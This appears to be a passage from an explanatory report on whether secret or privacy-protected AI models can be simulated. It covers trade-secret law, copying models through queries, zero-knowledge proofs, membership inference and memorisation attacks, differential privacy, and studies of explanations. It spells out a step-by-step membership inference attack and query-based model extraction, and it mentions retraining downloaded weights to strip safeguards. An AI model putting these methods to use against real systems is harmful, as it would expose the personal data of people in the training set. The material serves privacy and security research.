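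Owners also worry that people will game a published model. Whether this is a good reason for secrecy depends on the inputs. If the bank published its loan rule, applicants might pay their bills on time, which is what the bank wants. But if having a landline improved an applicant's score, people might install one without becoming more likely to repay. Wisconsin Supreme Court justices noted that COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, which a defendant can't change, so the worry about gaming applies mainly to interview answers. Defendants would have a reason to lie about drug use if they knew that admitting it would add points. The court system could publish the weights for criminal history and still check interview answers against other records.

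The security argument for secrecy is stronger for fraud detection. A thief with a copy of a bank's fraud model could test thousands of fake transactions in private until one passed. If he had to submit them to the bank, it could notice the pattern and block him. Someone who downloads a language model's parameters can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the parameters back. But this argument applies only to particular models and doesn't justify hiding how a court calculates a risk score. Protecting personal data may be a separate reason to withhold a model.

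### How a rival can rebuild a secret model

A rival who can submit trial applications may need only a few to copy a small model. Suppose the bank's website shows each applicant's exact score. The rival could enter one applicant with no years in work and no late payments (score 0), one with only a year in work (score 3), and one with only a late payment (score −2). If he knows the score is a weighted sum, he can work out the whole formula from these three queries. A weighted sum with 10,000 inputs would take 10,001 queries, which a computer could send automatically.

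Hiding the scores slows him down. If the website shows only yes or no, and accepts fractions of a year, the rival can look for the point where the answer changes. For an applicant with no late payments, he starts with a range from 0 to 16 years, tries the middle, and keeps the half that contains the change. Ten queries narrow the range to about six days and show that the applicant needs about 1.33 years. Another ten show that someone with five late payments needs about 4.67 years. Two points determine a straight line, so after 20 queries he can predict nearly every decision the bank will make, even though, like the broker, he can't recover the actual parameters.

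Explanations can reveal the same information faster. If the bank tells a refused applicant exactly how much longer she would need to have worked, that sentence is as useful to a rival as ten yes-or-no answers. Two such explanations would reveal the line between approval and refusal. An explanation that lists the points for each fact would reveal the weights directly. An explanation that gives every condition on an applicant's path through a decision tree reveals one branch, so a rival would need at least 32 explanations to copy a tree with 32 endings.

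Recovering a large language model exactly would take far more queries. If a model can choose from 100,000 tokens, each token it returns carries at most about 17 bits of information. The compressed version of Mistral Large 4 is about 5 trillion bits, so if nobody can compress it further, recovering a secret model of that size from its text alone would take at least 290 billion tokens. Those tokens would cost about $600,000 at Mistral AI's prices. No known method could recover the exact parameters of such a large model, even from that much text.

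A rival rarely needs an exact copy, however. It can collect many questions and the original model's answers, then train its own model to give similar answers. This takes much less data than making an exact copy, and the resulting model can be commercially useful even if its wording often differs. It is less useful for checking a particular output of the original, because the two models may differ in that case.

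Owners can make a model harder to copy by rounding its scores, limiting how many queries each customer can send, or banning automated queries. These limits also hinder users trying to learn what the model will do and researchers studying how it treats different groups. An owner could give approved researchers a higher query limit, but it would then be choosing who can scrutinize its model closely.

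### What the law requires

The clearest ruling on trade secrets and explanations comes from a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian phone company refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the case, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she might not be able to pay. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also disclosed a score that indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

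An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but another court in Vienna then had to decide what the company must hand over. The expert it appointed said that CK should get the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would receive the same value. She should also get a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after her own. With this information, CK could have calculated her score herself and worked out how a change in her circumstances would affect it.

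The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), gave her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, in a form she can easily understand. Merely handing over a complex formula or describing every step would not meet this requirement, because it would not be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

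The court's example of a good explanation is the answer to a counterfactual question. This may be more useful than a formula to someone refused a loan, because it can tell her what to change. But the answer covers only the changes the company chooses to describe, and she cannot check it. If she had the company's whole rule, she could test any change she liked.

A company can't avoid explaining its model by calling it a trade secret. If it thinks the information is protected, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judges ruled that Austria could not keep a law that normally denied people access if this would reveal a trade secret. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court must decide how much information CK gets. More than five years had already passed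 since the first ruling in her favour.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right that CK relied on, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can apply where an official makes the final choice. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and it does not require anyone to publish a model.

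A California law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets that covers twelve topics, according to a court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* An illustrator may therefore learn which collections a company used but not whether her own drawings were in them.

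xAI sued to block the law. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* says that the company bases its case on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. It argues among other things that the law is too vague and takes valuable property without compensation. California replies that the law requires factual information that helps consumers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, which supports the law, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large technology companies control what the public can learn about how these systems work.

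On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and the appeal judges seemed sceptical of its arguments at a hearing on 18 November (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). Popular AI found no published decision on the appeal as of 28 November.

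Even if California wins, the law will not help anyone calculate a model's output. A summary of the training data may slightly improve a user's mental model. For example, a user who learns that nearly all of the data was in English might expect more mistakes in Welsh, but she would not know which ones.

### How much AI developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that build large AI models on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, and the average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36.

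The average was 58 the year before, but the drop does not mean that companies became that much more secretive. The researchers also changed the indicators, scored some companies for the first time and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), raised the standard for several indicators. Some companies did disclose less, though. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

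A company's total score is a poor guide to whether anyone could simulate its model. Publishing the parameters earns one point out of 100, the same as disclosing how much water was used in training. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba publish the parameters of their main models but average only 30 points. A company could gain dozens of points by describing its suppliers, policies and customers without helping anyone predict its model's outputs.

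A few indicators are directly relevant to simulation. They measure whether a company discloses its system instructions, the text its model generates before an answer, a log of changes, and how much it compresses the model that customers use. Compression matters because a person who downloads the full version may get slightly different outputs from the ones customers see.

Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to look for the information. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that scores partly reflect effort. Some information may therefore be missing because nobody made the effort to publish it, rather than because it is a valuable secret.

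### Showing a model to inspectors

An owner who refuses to publish a model may still agree to show it to a regulator, a court or an auditor. De Laat proposed something similar for sensitive datasets, and the ruling in CK's case relies on the same idea. EU data protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work, and their staff must keep it confidential. EU rules on trade secret cases allow courts to limit who sees a secret document, but at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers must have access.

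A similar arrangement would have helped Loomis. If his lawyer and an expert had been allowed to see the formula after promising to keep it secret, they could have recalculated his scores and settled the question about gender in an afternoon. Northpointe could still have kept the formula from its competitors. The lawyer could not have explained everything to the public, but the judge would have known whether the scores were right.

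Inspection by a regulator helps the individual less. An auditor with full access can run a model on a million cases and find faults that no single user would notice, but she will usually report on the model's overall performance. If she reports that the model calculates 99.9 per cent of scores correctly, a defendant still doesn't know whether his own score is correct. He also has to trust that the owner has not changed the model since the inspection.

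Inspectors also need the expertise and time to use their access. The justices in Loomis could question lawyers for both sides but learned little about COMPAS, because neither side knew how it worked. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outside evaluators test a large language model before release, and that companies often published too little about their own tests for others to repeat them. Even an inspector who had every parameter could run such a model but not follow its calculations.

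### Proving an output without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An owner could use one to prove that a particular secret model produced a particular output from a particular input, which would reduce how much people must take on trust.

The owner first commits to the model by using a program to turn the list of parameters into a short code, then publishing the code. In practice nobody can find a second list that gives the same code, so the owner can't later swap in a different model without being caught. For a small model, the owner must add a long random number to the list before computing the code. Otherwise, if the bank's three parameters were whole numbers from 1 to 100, there would be only a million possible lists, and a rival could try them all on a laptop to find the one that gives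 the published code.

The owner then runs the model and writes the calculation as a large set of equations that connect the input, the hidden parameters, the intermediate results and the output. If every equation holds, the output is correct. The person checking the output can't see the hidden numbers, but she can test the equations with random challenges that the owner would almost certainly fail if any equation were false.

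A simpler problem shows why random tests can save so much work. Suppose someone claims to have multiplied two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. A checker can instead pick 1,000 random numbers, multiply the second table by them, and multiply the first table by the result. She then multiplies the claimed answer by the same random numbers and checks that the two results match. This takes only 3 million multiplications, and a wrong answer will almost never pass if the random numbers come from a large enough range. The checker here sees all of the tables, whereas zero-knowledge methods run similar tests on numbers that the owner has hidden.

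Checking a proof can take little computing, but the owner needs much more computing to produce one than to run the model. How much more depends on the method and the hardware. The difference hardly matters for a rule as small as the bank's, which takes four operations. Even a million times that is only 4 million, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. One token from Mistral Large 4 takes about 104 billion operations. If proofs took a thousand times as much work, and prices rose in proportion, a million tokens would cost $2,100 instead of $2.10. A company might pay that for a few disputed answers but not for every conversation.

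A proof of this kind could have shown Loomis that his scores came from the same model as everyone else's. Northpointe could also have dealt with the dispute about gender, at least in his case, by running the committed model on his answers twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and proving that both results were genuine. These proofs would not have shown that his recorded answers were true, that the model predicted reoffending well, or that using it was fair.

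A proof that each score was genuine would not have let Loomis's lawyer simulate the model. To learn how his score would change if he had 11 arrests instead of 12, she would have had to ask Northpointe to run the model again and prove the new result.

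## Models that would expose personal data

A public hospital that builds a model for its own doctors may still have to keep it secret to protect patients, even though the hospital has no rivals. Privacy can prevent outsiders from simulating a model in three cases: the model contains people's records, its predictions depend on other people's data, or its parameters and explanations could let someone work out facts about the people in the training data.

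### Models that contain records

Some models are little more than stored data. A bank could use a nearest-neighbour model to decide on a loan, finding the five past applicants most like the new one and approving the loan if at least three of them repaid. A person with a printed list of past applicants, sorted by years in work, could find the closest five in a few minutes. But simulating the model requires that list, so the bank can't let anybody do it without revealing its customers' financial histories.

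A support vector machine keeps only some of the records it was trained on. It draws a boundary between two groups, such as people who repaid and people who defaulted, and the records nearest the boundary determine where it lies. If the boundary is a straight line, the bank can combine those records into one weight per feature and publish only the weights. If the boundary is curved, the program usually compares each new case with the stored records, so a person could not repeat the calculation without them.

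A leaf of a decision tree may describe a single person, even though the tree does not store records. Suppose a hospital publishes a tree that predicts which patients have hepatitis C, along with the number of training patients at each leaf. One path leads through "over 85", "female" and "lives in Ashby" to a leaf marked "yes, 1 patient". A neighbour who knows that only one woman over 85 lives in Ashby has learned her diagnosis. Removing the count would leave him less certain, but a training program is unlikely to create a leaf for such a narrow group unless someone in the data belonged to it.

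The hospital could require at least 20 patients at every leaf. This would also make the tree smaller and easier to follow, though perhaps less accurate. But if all 20 patients at a leaf have hepatitis C, anyone who knows that a particular woman is among them can infer her diagnosis. Updates can also reveal a diagnosis. If a leaf shows 7 cases among 20 patients in May and 8 among 21 in June, anyone who knows which patient was added can infer that she has the disease.

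### Predictions that need other people's data

Suppose a film service predicts Ana's rating of a new film by finding the two users whose past ratings are most like hers and averaging their ratings of that film. They gave it 5 stars and 4 stars, so the service predicts that Ana will give it 4.5. Ana knows the method and all of her own ratings, but she can't calculate the 4.5 without seeing theirs. If the user who gave the film 4 stars changes that rating to 1, the prediction falls to 3, although nothing about Ana has changed. She can't work out the effect of changing her own ratings either, because a different pair of users might then be the closest.

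Publishing everyone's ratings without names would still expose personal data. Few people have given the same scores to the same ten films, so someone who knows ten of a colleague's ratings could probably find the rest.

A different design would let Ana do the calculation herself. The service could learn a short list of numbers for each film and publish those lists. Ana's device would then find the list of her own that best fits her past ratings. If her list is (2, 1) and the film's is (1.5, 1), her predicted rating is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. The films' numbers still come from everybody's ratings, but one person has little influence on the numbers for a film that thousands have rated.

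Scores that rank people against a comparison group, as COMPAS scores do, require even less disclosure. A table showing what share of the group falls below each raw score would let a defendant find his own rank without seeing anyone else's record.

### Working out who was in the training data

Even a model that contains no records can reveal whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Finding this out is called membership inference, and it can be as harmful as seeing the record itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who discovers that a man's record was in the training data knows that he has HIV.

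The attack works because models tend to fit the records they learned from better than new ones. In a typical version, the attacker takes these steps:

1. He obtains the record he wants to test, such as a neighbour's age, symptoms and test results.
2. He collects similar records and trains several models of his own, called shadow or reference models, on some of them.
3. He compares his models' outputs for records they learned from with their outputs for other records. He might find that they are typically 95 per cent confident about the first kind and 70 per cent confident about the second.
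4. He picks a threshold between the two, such as 85 per cent.
5. He enters his neighbour's record into the hospital's model. If its confidence is above 85 per cent, he guesses that the neighbour was in the training data.

He will make mistakes, because a model can be very confident about an easy case that it has never met.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested whether explanations would help an attacker. They mainly studied gradient explanations, which list how much a slight change in each input would change the output. For the bank's loan rule, this list is always 3 and −2, so it reveals the weights but nothing about who was in the data. For a neural network, the list differs from case to case. Training tends to push the boundary between answers away from the training records, so small changes to those records usually have little effect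 on the output. The researchers therefore guessed that a record was in the training data if the numbers in its explanation varied little.

They ran 100 attacks on each of six datasets. Half of the records they tested came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The gradient attack beat guessing on two datasets, one about shoppers (600 features) and one about hospital stays in Texas (6,170 features). It failed on two sets of images because the gradients varied widely between pictures. It also failed on datasets about diabetic patients and incomes, which had far fewer features.

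The attack depends partly on how closely a model fits its training data. The Texas model was correct on 98 per cent of its training records but only 52 per cent of new ones, which gave the attacker a gap to exploit. The income model was correct on 85 per cent of both. For an attacker who could measure the model's error on a record, the explanation added nothing. Explanations are therefore most useful to an attacker when the owner reveals the model's answer but not its confidence.

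Shokri and colleagues also attacked LIME and SmoothGrad, two methods that build an explanation by running the model on many slightly altered inputs. These attacks did no better than guessing. The LIME test was weak, though, because the researchers used only 1,000 training records to save time. At that size, even the gradient attack failed on the shopping data.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, reports that later attackers succeeded by using both methods in a different way. Liu and colleagues used explanations to find the most and least important parts of an image, altered those parts and recorded how the model's confidence fell. They measured success by AUC, here the chance that the attacker gives a random training record a higher score than a random new record. Guessing gives 0.5, and the attack scored between 0.915 and 0.931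 with seven explanation methods. But altering images without explanations also worked much better than older attacks, so explanations were only part of the reason for the attack's success.

The EU's Court of Justice suggested explaining to CK how far her data would have to change to alter the result, but this kind of explanation can also help an attacker identify records used to train the model. Training records tend to be further from the model's decision boundary, so a larger required change suggests that a record was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues describe one test on home-equity loans in which the attacker correctly flagged 5.13 per cent of training records while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of others. On several other combinations of data and method, the attacker did little better than guessing.

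That result is more worrying when a larger share of the people he tests were in the data. If he tests 1,000 people who were in the data and 1,000 who were not, he will flag about 51 of the first group and 10 of the second, so about 84 per cent of the people he flags will have been in the data. If he tests 100,000 people, of whom only 1,000 were in the data, he will flag the same 51 and about 990 others, and only about 5 per cent of those he flags will have been in the data.

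### Explanations that reveal whole records

Some explanations of a model's decision show people's records directly, because they consist of the training records that influenced the decision most. Shokri and colleagues tested this method on a simple model trained on 2,000 diabetic patients. When they asked it to explain a decision about a patient in the training data, the most influential record was the patient's own 33 per cent of the time. Explanations that showed five records included the patient's own 63 per cent of the time, and those that showed ten included it 75 per cent of the time.

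People with unusual records were often more exposed. When each explanation showed five records, the explanation for every child under ten included that child's own record. These children made up only 0.2 per cent of the data, or about four patients in each run. In the income data, however, the records of black people were less exposed than average.

An attacker can also recover new records by carefully choosing what to ask the model. Shokri and colleagues recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training records from a model that distinguished pictures of dogs from pictures of fish. The same attack recovered only about 81 of the 2,000 diabetic patients' records. The number of records it can recover depends on the number of features, which was 2,048 for the pictures and 127 for the patients.

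An explanation can also expose the person it is about. Suppose the bank sends an applicant a letter saying that she gained 12 points for employment and lost 6 for late payments. Anyone who intercepts the letter and knows the published weights, 3 points for each year in work and −2 for each late payment, can work out that she has 4 years in work and 3 late payments. Oksuz and colleagues describe similar attacks on more complicated explanations, including one that researchers demonstrated on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. An owner should therefore protect an explanation as carefully as the record it is based on.

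Oksuz and colleagues report that Naretto and colleagues found that a simpler substitute for a secret model can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original does. The leak grew as the substitute matched the original more closely and as it overfitted. But users need a close match to predict the original's output from the substitute. Once the owner has released the substitute, limiting the number of queries no longer helps, because anyone can run their own copy.

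### What language models memorise

Membership inference is harder on large language models because training even one reference model is expensive and membership is not clear-cut. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text that was not in the training data may overlap heavily with one that was.

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, to see how well a strong attack could work. When they trained the target model in the usual way, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. Repeating training data made the attack more effective. For a model with 44 million parameters, training twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it raised the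 AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

A more direct danger is that a language model will reproduce private text. Researchers have extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages from such models, some rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Models reproduce more when they are larger or when their training data contain more repetition. Researchers commonly test for this by giving the model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it continues with the next 50, as described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

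A model can correctly continue a passage it has not memorised, since some text is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compare training passages with similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as later Wikipedia entries. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public. It correctly continued about 7.5 per cent of the training passages for 10 tokens, and about 1.8 per cent of the new ones. Roughly 24 per cent of the apparent cases of memorisation were therefore false positives.

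The comparison can also detect memorised text that the model would almost never produce. For some books, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability above about 10⁻²⁷ for a particular 50-token passage showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised it. A user would have to ask about 10²⁷ times to see a passage with that probability. Someone who has downloaded the parameters can calculate the probability by multiplying the probabilities of the 50 tokens, but only if she already has the passage. In such cases, publishing the parameters can reveal that a document was in the training data without revealing what it contains.

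Passages that a model produces easily are a greater problem. A company that runs a chatbot can block an answer containing someone's address, but not once people have their own copies of the model.

### When a model counts as anonymous

EU data protection law applies only to personal data, so a model's owner needs to know whether the trained model itself counts as personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, issued on 17 December 2024 (CMS, *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*). The board wrote that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" (quoted in Varytimidou, *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*).

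Regulators have to judge each model separately. Under the test described in SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*, it must be very unlikely that anyone could identify, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into the model, or extract their personal data by querying it. The owner has to show this with evidence, according to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*.

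The bank's loan rule should pass easily if the bank learned its three parameters from thousands of customers. A nearest-neighbour model would fail because it stores its training records in readable form. A large language model is harder to assess. Its developer could report that many attempts to extract personal data had failed, but Cooper and colleagues stress that a failed attempt does not show that a model has memorised nothing. Another prompt might succeed. An owner who wants stronger assurance needs a method that limits what any attack could extract, including attacks not yet invented.

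### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives this kind of assurance by adding random noise. It limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any published result. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

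Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. The second number, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for cases that break the main limit, and it is zero in the simplest version. If δ is zero and ε is 0.5, a result that has a 10 per cent chance without a patient's record can have at most a 16.5 per cent chance with it, because e^ε is about 1.65.

Suppose 5 patients at a clinic have hepatitis C and the clinic wants to publish the count with ε = 0.5. One patient can change the count by at most 1. The clinic adds to the count a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The scale of this noise is the largest possible change divided by ε, or 1 / 0.5 = 2. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8.

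The clinic might then publish a count of 7. This result is 1.65 times as likely if the true count is 5 as if it is 4, which is the largest ratio ε allows. Nobody can tell from the 7 whether a particular patient is included. The noise is large compared with 5, so the published count is not very useful, but the same noise would hardly matter if the true count were 5,000.

The guarantee also limits membership inference. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone is in the data, a result with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0 can raise this to at most 62 per cent. The limit rises to 88 per cent with ε = 2 and 98 per cent with ε = 4. Real attacks usually fall well short of these limits, but a large ε guarantees very little protection.

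Repeated answers weaken the protection. If the clinic added fresh noise to its count for each request, a person could ask 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the standard deviation from 2.8 to 0.28. A model's developer can avoid this problem by adding the noise during training. The parameters are then fixed, and anyone can run the published model as often as they like without learning more about the training data than the guarantee allows.

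This makes differential privacy unusually compatible with simulation. If the bank's noisy training produced weights of 3.2 and −1.9 instead of 3 and −2, an applicant could still calculate her score exactly. But the bank must use the noisy weights for its real decisions. If it published them but kept using the original ones, she would be simulating a different model. The main drawback is that the noisy model may make worse decisions.

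### The cost in accuracy

Nori and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy for explainable boosting machines, which learn a separate graph for each feature. To simulate one, a person reads a score from each graph and adds the scores, sometimes using a formula to turn the total into a probability. The table shows some of their results. For the first three tasks, it gives the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better. For house prices, it gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error, so lower is better.

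| Task | No privacy | ε = 4 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deaths | 0.847 | 0.835 | 0.818 | 0.793 |
| High incomes | 0.923 | 0.889 | 0.883 | 0.875 |
| Credit fraud | 0.965 | 0.969 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| California house prices | $51,644 | $73,754 | $76,827 | $79,967 |

The researchers describe the loss of accuracy as surprisingly small, which is fair for the first three tasks, and the fraud model lost no accuracy. But the error on house prices rose by 43 per cent even at ε = 4, which offers little protection in theory, and by 55 per cent at ε = 0.5.

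Noise can also produce false patterns. At ε = 1, the model of patient deaths gave 80-year-olds a much lower risk than people aged 77 or 82, which is almost certainly wrong. Doctors could see this dip on the model's graph for age and remove it, but with a large neural network they would have no such graph to check. Removing the dip would not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the doctors would use their general knowledge and not the patients' records.

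Noise added to protect privacy distorts results most for small groups, because the same amount of noise changes a count of 5 proportionally more than a count of 5,000. Nori and colleagues cite earlier findings that noise can reduce a model's accuracy more for minorities. Some of the people who most need protection from exposure may therefore receive the least accurate predictions.

The loss of accuracy is larger for language models. Google researchers trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, with ε of at most 2 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.24, compared with 39.75 for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without this protection. On ARC-E, a set of easy science questions, the scores were 51.78 and 71.34. Privacy protection explains only part of the gap, because Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer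 training method. The researchers say VaultGemma performs roughly as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

In return, the model showed no sign of memorisation in a test on about a million training samples, which used prompts and continuations of 50 tokens. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text. But the privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. The training program could sample some documents up to seven times. If all seven copies of a page contained the same private fact, the limit for that fact could be as weak as ε = 14, which allows a probability to change by a factor of more than a million.

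Anyone can download VaultGemma, but following its calculations by hand would still take about 63 years per token at one operation a second.

### Other ways to give people access

An owner who can't accept the loss of accuracy might publish synthetic records, which a program invents to resemble the real ones. If the bank replaced the past applicants in its nearest-neighbour model with invented ones, anyone could simulate the new model exactly. This would help an applicant if the bank used the new model to make its decisions. If it still used the real records, she could only estimate its decision, and the estimate might be wrong if her case were unusual. Synthetic records can also expose personal data, because the program may copy a real person too closely. The bank could train the program with differential privacy, but the noise would again reduce accuracy.

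Aggregated explanations reveal less about individuals. For example, a bank might announce that late payments were the main reason for 40 per cent of refusals. This would help a loan broker build a mental model, but it would not tell an applicant whether she would get a loan or what she would have to change.

Averages can also leak personal data. Suppose the bank reports that 100 customers had an average of 2.00 late payments, and then reports an average of 1.96 after one of them leaves. The totals are 200 and 194, so the customer who left had 6 late payments. To prevent this, the bank could add noise to the averages or publish them less often.

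Access in a secure setting, like the confidential inspection that could have helped Loomis, preserves the most ability to simulate the model. An expert could do both forward and counterfactual simulation exactly, while staff checked that she took no personal records away. Her client would have to trust her account of what she found. This arrangement would suit a dispute over a prison sentence better than a system that makes millions of film recommendations.

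Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no single defence works against every attack. An access control such as a login page, for instance, stops a stranger from requesting explanations, but it doesn't protect the contents of a letter that a customer has already shared.

None of these arrangements gives the public the original training data, and an owner may even destroy the data to protect people's privacy. Sarkar points out that explanations then can't refer to the examples that shaped the model. He compares this to explaining a river's course by the motion of its water while ignoring the valley. With only the parameters of the pneumonia model, for example, an analyst could see that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk but could not check the hospital's records to find out why.

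Without the training data, people also find it harder to tell whether a language model has worked out an answer or repeated one it memorised. Cooper and colleagues knew which Wikipedia passages OLMo 2 was trained on because its developers had published the data. An outsider checking whether a developer has protected people's privacy may need records the developer keeps private.

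## Predicting a model from explanations instead of running it

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it matches the way the model decides, from how well a person can use it to predict the model. A complete list of a model's parameters is perfectly faithful because it describes exactly how the model turns inputs into outputs, but the paper points out that people can hardly predict anything from it.

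A post-hoc explanation leaves out most of a model's calculation and is meant to let a person predict the output from what remains. Nobody could step through a very large model, so a person could only hope to simulate one this way. To test whether it works, researchers need to compare the predictions people make with an explanation to those they make without one. Several studies have measured only one of the two.

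### Five kinds of explanation

For *Evaluating Explainable AI*, 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics tried to predict the outputs of neural networks. One task was to judge whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The other was to judge from a table of personal facts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In each test, a student used one of five kinds of explanation:

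- **LIME** fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one input and shows the five features it selects, with their weights.
- **Anchor** gives a condition that nearly guarantees the model's answer, such as the presence of a certain word.
- **Decision boundary** shows a series of small edits to the input that ends with the model changing its answer.
- **Prototype** shows the known example that the network treats as most similar to the input. Here the network really does decide by making this comparison, so the explanation is part of the model.
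- **Composite** combines the other four.

Explanations can make a prediction test too easy. LIME's display includes the model's output, so a person asked to predict the output for the same case can read it from the display. Three studies had used the same cases for explanation and prediction. A later study used two tests. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the answers for the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's answer for an altered input, first without and then with an explanation of its answer to the original.

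The students had to answer every question, because otherwise a method whose rules covered only a few easy cases could have looked better than it was. The researchers also balanced the cases so that knowing the true answers would not help the students predict the model.

The table shows how many percentage points students' accuracy rose or fell once they had explanations. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

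| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME on incomes (p = 0.014) and Prototype on the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Both estimates are imprecise, and the true gain from LIME could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. The table also contains 20 comparisons, so about one would pass the usual threshold by chance even if none of the explanations helped.

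Some of the gain may have come from practice, because nobody took the second round without explanations. Practice can't have helped much, though, since accuracy barely changed with most of the methods.

The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system had reached its answer. The researchers found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. In the income task, the Composite explanations had the second-highest average rating (5.1) but raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

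An explanation can be correct and still not help someone predict the model's answer, as one test item shows. The model rated a sentence about "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the presence of "bittersweet" as the condition for that answer. The altered sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule no longer applied, so it gave no clue that the model would now answer "negative". Similarly, a bank could truthfully tell an applicant that 4 years in work and 3 late payments are enough for a loan, and she still wouldn't know whether 3 years in work would be enough.

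Explanations can look far more useful than they are when a study does not balance cases the model got right with cases it got wrong. In *Proto-lm*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) built a language model that classifies text by comparing it with prototypes. Online workers who saw the prototypes reproduced 90 per cent of its decisions on film reviews, while those who saw LIME explanations reproduced 87.3 per cent. Xie and colleagues also asked workers to decide without any explanation, but they do not describe balancing the cases. Their best model was right about 97 per cent of the time on this task, so a worker who ignored the explanations and judged every review correctly could have done better than 90 per cent.

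### Language models' explanations of themselves

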